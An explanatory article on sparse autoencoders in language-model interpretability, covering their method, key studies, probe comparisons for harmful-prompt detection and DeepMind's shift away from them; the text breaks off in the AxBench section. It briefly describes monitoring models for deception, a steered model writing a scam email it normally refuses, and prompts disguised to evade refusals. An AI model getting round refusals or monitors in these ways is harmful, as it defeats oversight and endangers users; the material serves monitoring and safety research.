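# Sparse autoencoders and the explanation of language model behaviour: the evidence of 2025 and 2026

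## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it was meant to explain

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a short list of active units, out of thousands or millions, and researchers hope that a person can say what each unit stands for. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research on how the internal parts of neural networks produce their outputs. From 2023 on, it became one of the field's main tools for studying language models.

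### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. One can picture a list of *d* numbers as an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions, which is why papers often refer to directions. Many SAEs take their input from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

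Reading an activation one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and an investigator learns very little from knowing that it is active.

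One explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed using very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each feature (a property such as "this text is in Korean") as a direction in activation space. In *d* dimensions only *d* directions can be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, though with some interference, in which one feature's activity looks like faint activity in others. Interference matters less when features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important. When they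 were mostly inactive, it represented additional features in directions that were not all at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from this to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are also not proof of superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours the neuron that fires on two, although nothing is in superposition. The superposition hypothesis itself came under challenge in October 2026, but in 2023 it gave researchers a clear programme, which was to find the overlapping directions in which features were thought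 to be hidden.

### From activation to code and back

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a code *z*, a much longer list of numbers that are nearly all zero:

z = ReLU(W h + c)

W and c hold learned weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of *z* belongs to one latent, and a latent "fires" when its entry is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

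ĥ = b + D z

Each column of D is the direction that one latent contributes, and *b* is a fixed offset. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. A latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the language model represents. Most papers use "feature" for both, which assumes that latents match the model's features, although this is disputed.

Training changes only the SAE. The language model stays frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out in a recent restatement of the method, and nobody supplies labels. The SAE adjusts its weights to make the following loss small across a large sample of activations:

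loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, weighted by λ. Without a penalty of this kind, the problem has no single answer, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct the same activation in many ways.

A two-dimensional example shows how the penalty favours a sparser code. Take a dictionary with three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and an activation of (1.2, 1.6). Coefficients of 1.2 and 1.6 on the first two directions reconstruct the activation perfectly, as does a coefficient of 2 on the third direction alone, or any weighted average of these two codes. Reconstruction error is zero in every case, so only the penalty differs. It is 2.8 for the code with two active latents, 2 for the code with one,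 and in between for the weighted averages. The loss is therefore lowest for the code with one active latent.

The penalty also makes the rebuilt activation slightly too short. With λ at 0.4, the lowest loss in this example comes from a coefficient of 1.8 instead of 2, because the smaller coefficient reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The rebuilt activation is then (1.08, 1.44). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) lists this effect, called shrinkage, among the drawbacks of L1. An SAE could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making a latent's coefficient smaller and its direction longer. SAE designers prevent this by fixing the length of the directions or by multiplying the penalty by that length.

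Suppose the language model tracks two separate properties along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they happen to occur together in a ratio of three to four. The single latent at (0.6, 0.8) would still give a lower loss. Sparsity is an assumption about how networks store information, and a low loss does not show that the assumption is correct. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the whole space with directions, yet would reveal no structure.

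An SAE's encoder computes each code in one pass of multiplication and thresholding, rather than searching for the best code for each input. Bricken and colleagues tried more exact methods of dictionary learning but preferred SAEs, partly because SAEs scale to billions of examples and partly because a stronger method might recover information that the language model cannot use.

Several designs differ mainly in how they keep the code short:

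- A **ReLU** SAE zeroes negative values and relies on the L1 penalty to push the rest down.
- A **TopK** SAE keeps the *k* largest values on each token and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty. In the example above, an encoder that measures how far the activation points along each direction gets 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and with *k* = 1 only the 2 survives, at full strength.
- A **BatchTopK** SAE spends the same budget across a whole batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one, and switches to a fixed threshold once training is over.
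- A **JumpReLU** SAE learns a threshold for each latent and passes any value above it unshrunk. Each latent then fires independently of the others, which is why *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) put JumpReLU in place of TopK after training.
- A **Matryoshka** SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activation by itself, on top of a sparsity rule such as BatchTopK. The aim is for the small inner dictionaries to hold general properties and the outer ones the details.

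Two figures usually describe a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures, where 1 is perfect. The error term, e = h − ĥ, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Changing an activation without breaking it

A trained SAE provides a description that researchers still have to check against the model. Three techniques are very common in this work, and none strictly requires an SAE. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether a prompt is harmful. Steering changes activations while the model runs in order to change its output. Ablation sets a latent or some other component to zero to see what the model does without it.

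To steer or ablate with an SAE, an investigator alters the code from *z* to *z'* and has to put something back into the model. The naive choice is the new reconstruction, b + D z'. This discards the error term as well, so any change in the model's behaviour mixes the effect of the edit with the damage from a faulty reconstruction. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, therefore set out an edit that keeps it:

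h' = b + D z' + e = h + D(z' − z)

In the two-dimensional example with the shrunken coefficient of 1.8, the error term is (0.12, 0.16). If no latent is changed, the formula returns the original activation, (1.2, 1.6), whereas the naive method returns (1.08, 1.44). Ablating the latent under the formula subtracts exactly 1.8 times its direction and leaves the error term unchanged. The formula does not guarantee that the model would ever produce the edited activation by itself. A large coefficient can create an activation that no ordinary text produces, and the model's response to it may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

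### The results of 2023 and 2024

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues already used an edit of this form in September 2023, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To test whether latents were easier to understand than other units, they used an automated interpretability score. A language model reads text on which a latent fires, writes a label, and then predicts from the label where the latent will fire in other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. On average, latents scored higher than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, principal and independent component analysis. Scores varied widely between latents, though, and the first five in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The average advantage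 also shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last.

They also ran a causal test on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to ...", which the model should complete with "Bob". They recorded the latents on a variant with another name and copied them into the model's processing of the original sentence. Changing the model's prediction by a given amount took fewer latents than principal components.

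Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, published a much closer study the following month on a model with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations and focused on one with 4,096 latents. One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and no single neuron was equivalent to it. Because the team had picked such cases for being easy to check, one author also rated a wider sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median latent scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not even form a hypothesis about it. The gap is large, but all the ratings came from that one author.

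To estimate how much of the network they had explained, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The model kept 79% of the predictive benefit that the layer provides. They advised taking this number "with a significant grain of salt", and said that how much they had explained was the question they were least able to answer.

It was unclear whether any of this would work on a commercial model until May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents responded to the same subject in several languages and in images,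 although the SAEs were trained only on text. Others appeared to track bugs in code, flattery or deception. The share of latents that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens rose with dictionary size, from about 2% in the smallest to 65% in the largest, which left roughly 12 million working latents out of 34 million.

The best-known of these latents responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When it was turned up, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours as a public demonstration. Another latent responds to scam emails, and turning it up led the model to write one it would normally have refused to write.

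In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, and changed the training recipe to keep dead latents to 7%. They also proposed a more demanding measure of what a reconstruction loses. When they ran GPT-4 on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, its predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on the older measure, which uses a model with that activation zeroed as its baseline. Zeroing the residual stream does so much harm that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 10% figure is more informative, and it means that much of what GPT-4 uses was in the error term.

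Bricken and colleagues hoped to use sparse autoencoders to monitor a network for particular latents, change its behaviour in predictable ways, and demonstrate that it uses a given property to produce a given output. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic's announcement of the Claude 3 Sonnet results, lists watching for deception, steering models away from bias, and removing dangerous subject matter as possible uses. It also acknowledges that finding a full set of features would take far more computation than training the model did, and that finding a model's representations does not show how the model uses them. Templeton and colleagues also warned against reading too much into a latent for deception, since a model can represent the concept of lying without itself lying.

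### Four claims and the evidence each needs

"SAEs work" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement since 2024 comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims, which in plain terms are recovery, description, mechanism and usefulness. They grade the evidence for the last three and handle recovery separately, because there is no agreed list of a real language model's true features to check against.

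| Claim | What it asserts | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The latents match the features that the model itself represents | Low reconstruction error | A match with known features in synthetic data; in a real model, only partial checks |
| Description | A label says accurately when a latent fires, or what it does to the output | A label that fits selected examples | Correct predictions on unseen text, including near misses, and a label that does not fit neighbouring latents equally well |
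| Mechanism | The latents show the computation that the unmodified model performs | Latents that fire together; changes in behaviour without controls | Controlled changes to the input, control of reconstruction error, and tests of other routes to the same output |
| Usefulness | The latents help with a stated task | A few chosen successes | Results on new data against well-tuned alternatives with the same information, with side effects measured |

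Recovery is the most ambitious of the four and the hardest to test. Researchers can build artificial data from directions they have chosen and see whether an SAE finds them. Lamsiyah and colleagues report one such experiment, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 known directions when it could use 20 latents at a time, but 23.4% of the same directions when it could use 50. Nobody knows the right setting for a real model. There are also other signs that recovery is imperfect, such as specialised latents that respond to some cases in place of a general latent, and dictionaries that differ from one training run to the next. Gao and colleagues partially checked recovery in GPT-4 by looking for single latents that matched 61 properties they expected the model to represent. They admit that this assumes the properties people think of are the natural ones.

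A label for a latent can be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high automated score because it covers every case where the latent fires, and the score gives too little weight to the other places where "stop" occurs and the latent doesn't fire. This mistake is more likely with rarer and more specific latents, so the problem grows with the size of the dictionary.

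The natural way to test a claim about mechanism is to change a latent and watch the output, but the output can change as predicted even when the claim is wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example, adapted from a 2024 argument. A model's activation has three coordinates, and its output is the sum of the last two. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. In normal operation only the third coordinate affects the output, because the output ignores the first and the second is always zero. Now transplant from A into B only the part of the activation that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0). B becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output changes from 0 to 1, which suggests that this direction causes the difference between the outputs. But the third coordinate, which actually causes it, has not changed. The edit used a difference in the first coordinate to change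 the second, which the model never normally uses. The opposite error also happens, since ablating something the model does use may have no effect if a second pathway compensates. A mechanistic claim therefore needs tests of the pathway itself, and much of that work relies on transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate what a layer computes.

How useful an SAE is depends on the task and the alternatives. Removing the latents that mark a text's language can help a search system match documents across languages, while a system meant to answer in French needs that signal strengthened. Neither result shows whether the latents are the model's own units, and a latent can be useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of its mechanism is false. SAEs also need to be compared fairly with other methods. Where the investigator already knows what to look for, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend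 starting with a well-tuned linear probe, and for control they would try directions computed straight from the activations before training an SAE. They see a better case for an SAE where one reusable set of latents can serve many questions, including ones nobody had thought of when training began.

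## Detecting harmful requests: sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Screening prompts for harmful requests is a simple test of whether SAEs are useful, because the investigator knows what to look for, has labelled examples, and can give an SAE and a linear probe the same activations. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published such a comparison in a post titled *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They also announced that the team was turning away from basic research on SAEs.

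The team had invested heavily in SAEs but could not test recovery directly, so it looked for a task that people outside interpretability care about and where there was some reason to expect an SAE to do well. The team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help reveal deception in a model, they should already make something new possible.

### Why unfamiliar data should have favoured SAEs

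An SAE learns its latents without labels, so nobody expected it to beat a linear probe on data resembling the probe's training set. It seemed more likely to do so on out-of-distribution data, which differ in kind from the training data.

Smith and colleagues explain this by distinguishing three things a probe can learn. The first is noise, meaning accidents of individual training examples, which matters less with enough data. The second is a spurious correlation, which holds throughout the training data but fails elsewhere. An early version of their own dataset had such a correlation, because some of the harmless prompts were questions and all the harmful ones were instructions. They noticed this by inspecting SAE latents and corrected it. The third is the true signal, which holds both in the training data and elsewhere. A linear probe has a weight for every dimension of the activation, so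 it can combine many weak cues, while a probe restricted to a few latents can't. If the latents stood for concepts such as danger or violence, the few most useful ones should carry the true signal, and a probe built on them should still work when the data changes.

The team tested this on Gemma 2 9B IT, an open model with 9 billion parameters that Google trained to follow instructions. They took activations from layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Each label recorded what the user wanted, so a prompt counted as harmful even if the model complied.

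To make the task harder, the team disguised some harmful requests with added text meant to get past the model's refusals. They also put harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it. The training data had four disguises and two innocent tasks. The out-of-distribution set had two new disguises, two new innocent tasks and prompts from other sources, including a collection of innocent prompts that models often refuse by mistake. When disguises varied in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training data. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

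The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that the team had released in 2024. Their training data lacked the chat model's own replies, and the team worried that the SAEs had missed concepts specific to conversation. The team therefore also fine-tuned them on chat data. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch made little further difference.

### The results

Smith and colleagues report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose a detector scores three harmful prompts at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones at 0.5 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the detector orders all but one correctly (0.4 is below 0.5), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering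 gives 1.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set, though the best latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the linear probe in some out-of-distribution tests.

Probes that combined several latents did well on familiar data. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that fitting the training set took about 20 latents, but their detailed results show that five were enough to close most of the gap with the dense linear probe. On unfamiliar data, these k-sparse probes did distinctly worse, while the dense probe did almost as well as before. The team had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

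The team also trained a dense linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. Its AUROC was only 0.0018 lower than the ordinary probe's on held-out data from the training distribution, but 0.048 lower out of distribution, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned SAE. A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 misorders about one pair of harmful and harmless requests in a thousand, and a loss of 0.048 raises that to about one in twenty. This probe was not restricted to a few latents, so sparsity in the probe cannot explain the loss. The SAE had left information in its error term that mattered little on the training distribution but a good deal outside it.

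The linear probe's score also calls for caution, because AUROC does not account for how rare harmful prompts are. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms for every harmful prompt. Smith and colleagues were still surprised by how well the probe did for a method that needs so little compute, and they expected it to have practical uses in monitoring.

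### Would a perfect SAE have won?

The team was less sure of the explanation than of the result. One possibility is that "harmful intent", as the datasets define it, isn't a simple combination of a few basic concepts. Even if an SAE's latents matched the model's concepts exactly, a sparse probe would then find no small set of latents that captured it. The definition might also depend heavily on the judgement of whoever labelled the data, although it would then be odd that a linear probe generalises so well.

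The SAEs themselves may also be at fault. They may have learned the relevant concepts in a muddled form, or their dictionaries may lack some of the necessary directions. Spurious patterns may also have clean latents of their own, in which case a sparse probe could rely on them as easily as on the true signal. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these causes act together. Better training might fix muddled or missing latents, but it wouldn't help if the concept has no sparse description.

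In the discussion that followed, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, took the first possibility further. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, sparse probes might have no real advantage over dense ones. In his view, the experiment tests a general hypothesis about classification, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. He thought it would be fairer to let a person read the latents' labels and decide which ones the probe may use.

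Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied to Marks that he would have been content with an SAE that performed nearly as well as the linear probe. He thought the size of the gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAE was poor. He added that he had changed his mind because of many other results as well as this one.

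Another participant in the exchange with Marks suggested that the model might have a concept that overlaps with harmful intent but isn't identical to it. An SAE could represent this concept faithfully and still lose on a benchmark that uses the human definition. A better test of such an SAE would be whether it helps predict the model's behaviour, for example whether the model will refuse a prompt it has partly read.

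These objections count strongly against treating the experiment as evidence on recovery. They don't affect the practical comparison, because the linear probe is still the better choice for detecting harmful prompts in Gemma 2 9B IT. They also don't explain the result for the probe on reconstructions, because the perfect SAE that Marks imagines would have no error term and so would lose no information.

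### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

A broader study from the same months, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), makes it less likely that harmful intent is simply a bad concept for SAEs. It compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from whether a headline appeared on the front page to whether one statement follows from another. Kantamneni and colleagues presented the work at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

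They used the base version of Gemma 2 9B for the main experiments and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task they ran the SAE on the activation of the last token and measured, for every latent, how far its average differed between the two classes:

Δᵢ = | mean of zᵢ over positive examples − mean of zᵢ over negative examples |

The researchers kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this regression with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

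With so many SAEs and settings available, a researcher could easily pick whichever happened to score best on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows", in which they choose the method that scores best on validation data and only then measure it on test data. They ran the procedure once with five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added, to measure how much SAE probes help someone who already has the other methods. With plentiful, balanced data, SAE probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. An extra method can lower the test score when it wins on validation data by luck.

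Ordinary conditions were never the main hope for SAEs, so the study moved on to four harder ones:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** positive examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
- **Label noise:** the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- **Covariate shift:** the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, for example through translation into another language.

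Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of scarcity or imbalance, even though the procedure chose them for as many as 40 datasets. With noisy labels or shifted prompts, validation results don't reliably predict test results, so in these two conditions the study compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better with noisy labels and often did worse on the eight shifted datasets.

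One of the shifted tasks shows how an SAE probe can fail. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, with training in English and testing in French. A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. Kantamneni and colleagues then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. An English-speaking investigator would have had little reason to doubt the label.

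The researchers also tried something close to the test that Marks considers fair, but with a language model instead of a human judge. The model ranked eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task, and the researchers discarded the low-ranking ones. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were far smaller than the drop caused by the shift, and a third task seemed to need all eight latents. Spurious latents therefore caused some of the drop, but probably only a minor part. The larger part occurred because relevant latents stopped responding when the data changed.

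Parts of the design favour the ordinary methods. Kantamneni and colleagues used five of them but only logistic regression on the SAE latents, and they ran the main experiments on layer 20 because the ordinary methods did best there. A concept with a clean latent at another layer but not at layer 20 would count against the SAE. They also caution that probing is a proxy, and that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage over a linear probe. The study is not fully independent of DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. However, Smith and colleagues cite a separate group, the safety organisation Apollo Research, which found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

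### Three positive reports and their baselines

Several researchers had reported the opposite. In October 2024 Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. The SAE classifiers matched or slightly outperformed classifiers on raw activations on most of the synthetic test sets. The best result was on prompts that the team had translated into other languages and encodings, where AUROC was 0.96 for the SAE and 0.90 for raw activations. Raw activations did slightly better on a set of prompts called "human".

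The SAE classifier's advantage depended on how it combined values across tokens. For each latent, Bricken and colleagues took the highest value anywhere in the prompt, a procedure called max-pooling. They also max-pooled the raw activations, one dimension at a time, but this works badly because it can mix values from different tokens. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with activations (2, 0) and (0, 2). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), they measure 1.2 and 1.6. Max-pooling gives (2, 2), which measures 2.8, far more than either token. A latent already has its own direction, so its maximum is how strongly it activated on a single token.

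Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built an alternative that lets a raw-activation probe use the whole prompt. It learns two directions, q and v, and computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), with aₜ = softmax over tokens of (xₜ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The direction q determines how much weight each token gets (softmax turns the values into positive weights that sum to 1), and v is the direction used to classify. Last-token SAE probes had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of a subset, but the figure fell to 8.7% when both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either last-token or pooled methods. More than half of the apparent gain had come from giving the SAE probes tokens that the baselines did not use. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have the biology data, so they could not check whether the SAE advantage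 in Anthropic's result would also have shrunk. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

Bricken and colleagues also found that a classifier using only the error term did about as well as one using the latents. They thought shrinkage might be the reason, since a latent that fires too weakly leaves part of its direction in the error term, but they didn't pursue this. Whatever the cause, a good score from the latents doesn't show that the SAE has kept the relevant information out of the error term.

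Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, made a stronger claim. They used Gemma Scope SAEs on three Gemma 2 models to detect harmful prompts, attempts to get round a model's refusals, and toxic text in five languages. For each latent they added up its values over all the tokens and then recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Their classifiers reached a macro F1 above 0.8 and often beat the baselines. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of target items that the classifier finds, and macro F1 averages it over the classes.)

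Gallifant and colleagues compared the SAE classifier with two baselines, a word-count method and a probe on the last token's activation. The SAE classifier therefore had information from every token, while the activation probe had it from only one. They also plotted the activation baseline as an average over all three models, which makes it easier for the larger models to beat. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole disagreement with Kantamneni to pooling, because both studies examined pooling and they also differ in models, data, choice of latents and classifier. That is fair, but the claim that the SAE classifier is superior remains unsupported, because Gallifant and colleagues did not report results for the obvious competitor, a pooled probe on raw activations.

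The best evidence for SAE classifiers comes from a commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that finds personal data, such as names and addresses, in English and Japanese messages to an AI agent. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, and Rakuten is a Japanese technology company. To protect users, the team trained every detector on synthetic messages and tested it on real ones, so the training and test data unavoidably differed. The detectors ran on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and classified each token separately.

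On real messages, the SAE probes found a larger share of the personal data than probes on raw activations. The baselines were more thorough than those in the other two reports. The team tried logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees for each kind of input, and also built and extensively tuned attention probes. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, which Goodfire calls the first known use of SAEs by a company to guard a language model.

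The team also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, on the same task. DeBERTa matched the SAE probes when detections had to have exact boundaries, and beat them when detections only had to cover half of an item. In a separate comparison by language, on data like the training data, the SAE probes led in Japanese and in mixed text but not in English alone. Goodfire does not treat that comparison as exact, because the SAEs and the underlying model differed between languages.

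In the same report, probing Llama 3.1 8B for personal data gave an F1 of 96%, against 51% for prompting the same model, and cost 10 to 500 times less than using larger models of comparable accuracy. Neither comparison shows whether SAEs help. Goodfire notes that the saving applies to any probe on a small model, with or without an SAE.

Goodfire was surprised that the SAE probes won, and its explanations remain hypotheses. The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger than in earlier studies. The SAE had only eight times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, where others mostly used 32 times as many, and a smaller dictionary may split concepts into fewer specialised pieces. Classifying tokens also differs from classifying whole prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B has limited ability in Japanese. Goodfire hasn't since claimed that SAE probes are better in general. The notes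 for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a later interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, list detecting personal data among the tasks on which SAE latents sometimes do worse than raw activations.

The Rakuten result is an exception to the pattern, and it supports trying an SAE probe when a project has to train on artificial data and serve several languages. But the result covers only one task and comes from a company with an interest in the method, and a fine-tuned model did as well or better.

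### What Google DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues described their probing results as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also gave weight to Kantamneni's study, a failed attempt to use SAEs to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and the AxBench results on steering. They thought the SAE successes they knew of were mostly niche or contrived. They argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs outperform other methods.

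The team decided only to give less priority to fundamental research on SAEs "for the moment", and would keep using them as a tool. It thought that the field had probably invested too much in them, and that SAEs and related techniques were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so. It said explicitly that it was not calling SAEs useless or telling others to stop working on them. It still expected them to help in exploring puzzling behaviour, and said it might return to the fundamental research if someone made progress on their core faults. Work on those faults seemed more valuable to the team than further small gains in reconstruction at a given sparsity. It planned to work instead on subjects such as comparing models before and after training, and models that researchers deliberately train to deceive.

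In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as a simple, boring technique that works.

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team drew a general policy from this episode in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up the aim of reverse-engineering a whole network and asked researchers to choose tasks with measurable outcomes and start with the simplest method that might work. The paper uses SAEs as a cautionary example. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, but now thought it had learned little from those numbers about what an SAE could do. The prediction that interpretable classifiers would hold up better on new data "by and large seems to have been false". A footnote calls the Rakuten result an interesting counterpoint, but adds that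 the SAE lost there on English-only data.

In the statement, the team also calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, but recommends building a dataset where there is already a clear thing to study. It says it made the March decision because SAEs didn't seem useful enough to justify the investment in them. The team allows that more ambitious work might succeed with time, and reports internal disagreement about how much effort should go into curiosity-driven research.

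Three weeks later the same team released a much larger set of SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 family, along with models that span several layers. In the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) list five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs on every layer. They say the release responds to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour in several steps. Each SAE for a base model has a version fine-tuned for the corresponding chat model, as Smith and colleagues had recommended after their probing experiments.

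The release is consistent with the decision in March, which kept SAEs as a tool. In the announcement, the team repeats that fundamental research on SAEs remains a lower priority. It does not appear to have announced a different position in 2026.

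## Steering a model's output: the AxBench dispute

Steering tests whether SAEs help people change what a model does. In January 2025 the AxBench benchmark applied the technique behind Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration to hundreds of concepts, and steering with SAEs worked far worse than telling the model what to write about.

### Turning up a latent

Suppose an investigator wants a model to mention horses in its answers. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists latents from many SAEs, with labels written by language models. The investigator picks a latent labelled "horses" and clamps it, fixing its value at a chosen strength α on every token. With the error term restored, the edit adds the latent's direction to the activation, multiplied by the difference between α and the latent's original value. If α is 40, the edit adds 37 times the direction where the original value was 3, and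 40 times the direction where it was 0. The model predicts its next token from the edited activation, and the edit is repeated for each new token. A simpler variant ignores the latent's original value and adds α times the direction on every token.

The steering strength needs tuning. If it is too low, the answer doesn't change, and if it is too high, the model repeats one word until it reaches its output limit.

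### How AxBench scores a response

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering at layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. At each layer they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept already had a latent labelled with it. Methods that learn from examples got 144 for each concept. Half were responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half were Gemma's ordinary responses.

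In the detection task, a method must identify whether a passage contains the concept. Some passages lack the concept but use a related word in another sense. In the steering task, Gemma answers ten everyday instructions for each concept while the method pushes it towards the concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best one for each concept, and scored it on the other five.

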